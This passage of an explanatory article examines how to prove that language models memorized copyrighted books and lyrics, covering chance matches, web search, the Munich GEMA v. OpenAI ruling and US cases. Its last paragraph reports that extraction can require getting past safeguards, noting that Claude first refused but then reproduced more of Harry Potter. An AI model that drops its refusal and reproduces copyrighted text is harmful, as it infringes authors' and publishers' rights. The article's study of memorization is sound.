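GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* is a better check on the 100-word rule. The model got past the first request and wrote scenes with the novel's characters, themes and plot, but in its own words. None of this text formed a block of 100 matching words, so the share recovered was zero. At least in this case, imitating the book was not enough to pass the rule. A stronger test would ask models to write at length from the openings of several hundred new novels and apply the same rule to the results.

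### Search, quotations and the prompt

Even a match that cannot be chance may come from somewhere other than the model's weights. If a chatbot can search the web, it may copy the text from a page during the conversation. The length and accuracy of the match cannot rule this out, because a copied page can be as long and exact as the original. An examiner has to switch off search and record the setting. A control book, such as a novel released a few weeks before the test, provides only weak evidence against copying, because a search tool would find far fewer copies of it than of *Harry Potter*.

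Short matches are especially hard to trace to a book, because a block of 100 words may come from a review or study guide that quotes it. GPT-4.1's text from *Harry Potter* came entirely from the first chapter, and publishers often release opening chapters as free samples. The 821-word match is therefore good evidence that the model trained on that passage, but much weaker evidence that it trained on the whole novel. For all but the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely, Ahmed and colleagues likewise claim only that the text they recovered was in the training data.

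The prompt is the least likely source here. An opening sentence identifies the book to reproduce but, unlike a set of plot summaries, supplies hardly any of the wording of later chapters. Later in the conversation, the model can also draw on its earlier output, but that text also came from the model.

### Three claims that need different proof

In a lawsuit, ruling out chance may support any of three claims, which do not follow from one another:

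| Claim | Evidence that can establish it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on the text | The developer's records or admission, or a long, unpredictable match without search | A reply that the chatbot may have copied from the web |
| The model contains a copy | Output that reconstructs the text from the weights | Proof that the text was in the training data |
| The service gave a user a copy | A saved reply | Token probabilities that no user ever turned into text |

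Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* illustrates the gap between the first two claims, since it was in Llama's training data but the attempt to extract it failed. When a model can search the web, a match is weaker evidence about its training or weights because the model may have copied the text from a page it found, but the user has still received a copy.

Cooper and Grimmelmann address the second claim. Their definition of memorization requires a copy of a specific piece of training data, which excludes coincidental matches. The probability of producing the text must therefore be high enough to rule out coincidence. They set no numerical threshold and note that the probability is not always easy to quantify.

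In its lawsuit, the *New York Times* presented GPT-4 output that reproduced hundreds of words of its articles with a few scattered differences. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. Picking the best of a million attempts accounts for about 20 bits. At 3 bits per token, 300 words of ordinary prose carry about 1,200 bits, so selection could not explain such a match as coincidence. It could make the match unrepresentative of what ordinary users receive, but that is a separate objection. The prompts matter more for coincidence if they contain the article's wording. The newspaper's prompts ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs of an article, and an examiner should count only the words that follow them.

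### Coincidence in the Munich judgment

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German music rights society, against two OpenAI group companies. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The judgment is titled *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), roughly "Unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model".

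The court had to decide whether the models still contained the lyrics. It did not have to infer training from the output, because both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics, chorus or first verse of a named song were. For some tests, they had set up custom versions of the chatbot, described as experts in song lyrics, with online search switched off. The judgment records that the chatbot did not search the web for any of the disputed replies. The replies were recognizable but altered versions of the lyrics.

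GEMA argued that a chance match is possible in theory but that its probability becomes negligible beyond a certain length. OpenAI denied that the replies proved the models had stored anything. It argued that the lawyers had provoked the replies by testing prompts repeatedly and telling the chatbot to act as an expert. It also argued that nearly all the replies were hallucinations, meaning false or invented output, rather than faithful copies, and that the results were inconsistent.

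To show that a user can provoke almost any output, OpenAI presented a riddle with 13 tasks. Each had a one-word answer, such as the result of six times six or the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed two lines from each of two disputed songs. The riddle clearly supplied the text, because a model could solve it without having trained on either song. The court found that it supported GEMA's case instead, because GEMA had asked only a few plain questions without such elaborate steering, so the wording of the replies had to come from something other than the prompts.

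In two sentences, the court held that the replies were not the product of chance and statistical regularities, because the lyrics were too complex and too long for chance to be the cause. It cited Cooper and Grimmelmann, but gave no probability, minimum length or comparison with songs the models had not been trained on.

This reasoning is probably sound for the longer replies, because a song title may suggest the theme and part of the chorus but does not determine several verses. It is weaker for fragments, and OpenAI described the replies for two of the songs, "36 Grad" and "Männer", as fragmentary. Lyrics also repeat lines, so a word count overstates how much independent text a model has reproduced. Estimating the surprisal of each reply, or asking the same questions about songs released after the cutoff, would have shown how much the margin varied between songs.

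LG München I also accepted that researchers can detect memorization without knowing the training data, by using perplexity and entropy to measure the statistical certainty of a model's output. This goes further than the evidence allows, because certainty can be just as high for text that is merely predictable. The outcome did not depend on this point, because OpenAI had not disputed the training. A later court that used these measures to infer training would need a proper baseline.

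The court found that the models contained the lyrics and treated this as a reproduction under German copyright law. It was enough that the lyrics were fixed in the parameters as a whole and that a user could make them perceptible with simple prompts. GEMA did not have to identify a separate set of parameters that held each song. The court compared this to an MP3 file, which stores music in altered form and still counts as a copy. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) summarizes the ruling as finding that both the memorization in the model and the output to the user were acts of reproduction. The exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not those in the trained model.

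The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### When a probable output counts as a copy

An English court reached a different conclusion in November 2025, holding that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026 that US courts had not yet decided whether a model itself is a copy, although more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending.

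The US rulings that Ahmed and colleagues describe decided other questions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both from 2025, federal judges in California held that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judgments said the plaintiffs had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Without such outputs, the judges had no match to test for coincidence. In two other 2025 rulings, judges in New York allowed claims about similar outputs from OpenAI's models to proceed, but did not decide whether the outputs came from memorization.

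Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting that work is straightforward. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. If the weights contain a copy, the developer makes one by training the model, and a company makes another by downloading it, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the work. Fair use might still excuse both. If the model only assembles the text in response to particular prompts, the output may infringe, but the model probably does not.

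Both authors have a stake in the subject. Lemley has represented defendants in *Kadrey*, *Bartz* and a suit against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper has led much of the research on extracting books. They warn that an invalid procedure can make chance output look like memorization, so a court should examine how an expert obtained a match before accepting a claim of "extraction".

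Ruling out coincidence requires comparing the probability that a model produces a text with the probability for a model that was not exposed to it. Under the functional approach, a court would instead consider the probability itself and the effort involved to decide whether extraction is straightforward. Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* would therefore hardly count as a copy, because a user could not obtain it even in 100,000 attempts.

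Extracting text may also require getting past safeguards. Gemini and Grok continued *Harry Potter* on request, while Claude first refused but reproduced more of it. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the replies partly because the prompts were simple, and it accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output. How the text was extracted may therefore affect who is liable for the copy, but it doesn't affect whether the model was trained on the text.
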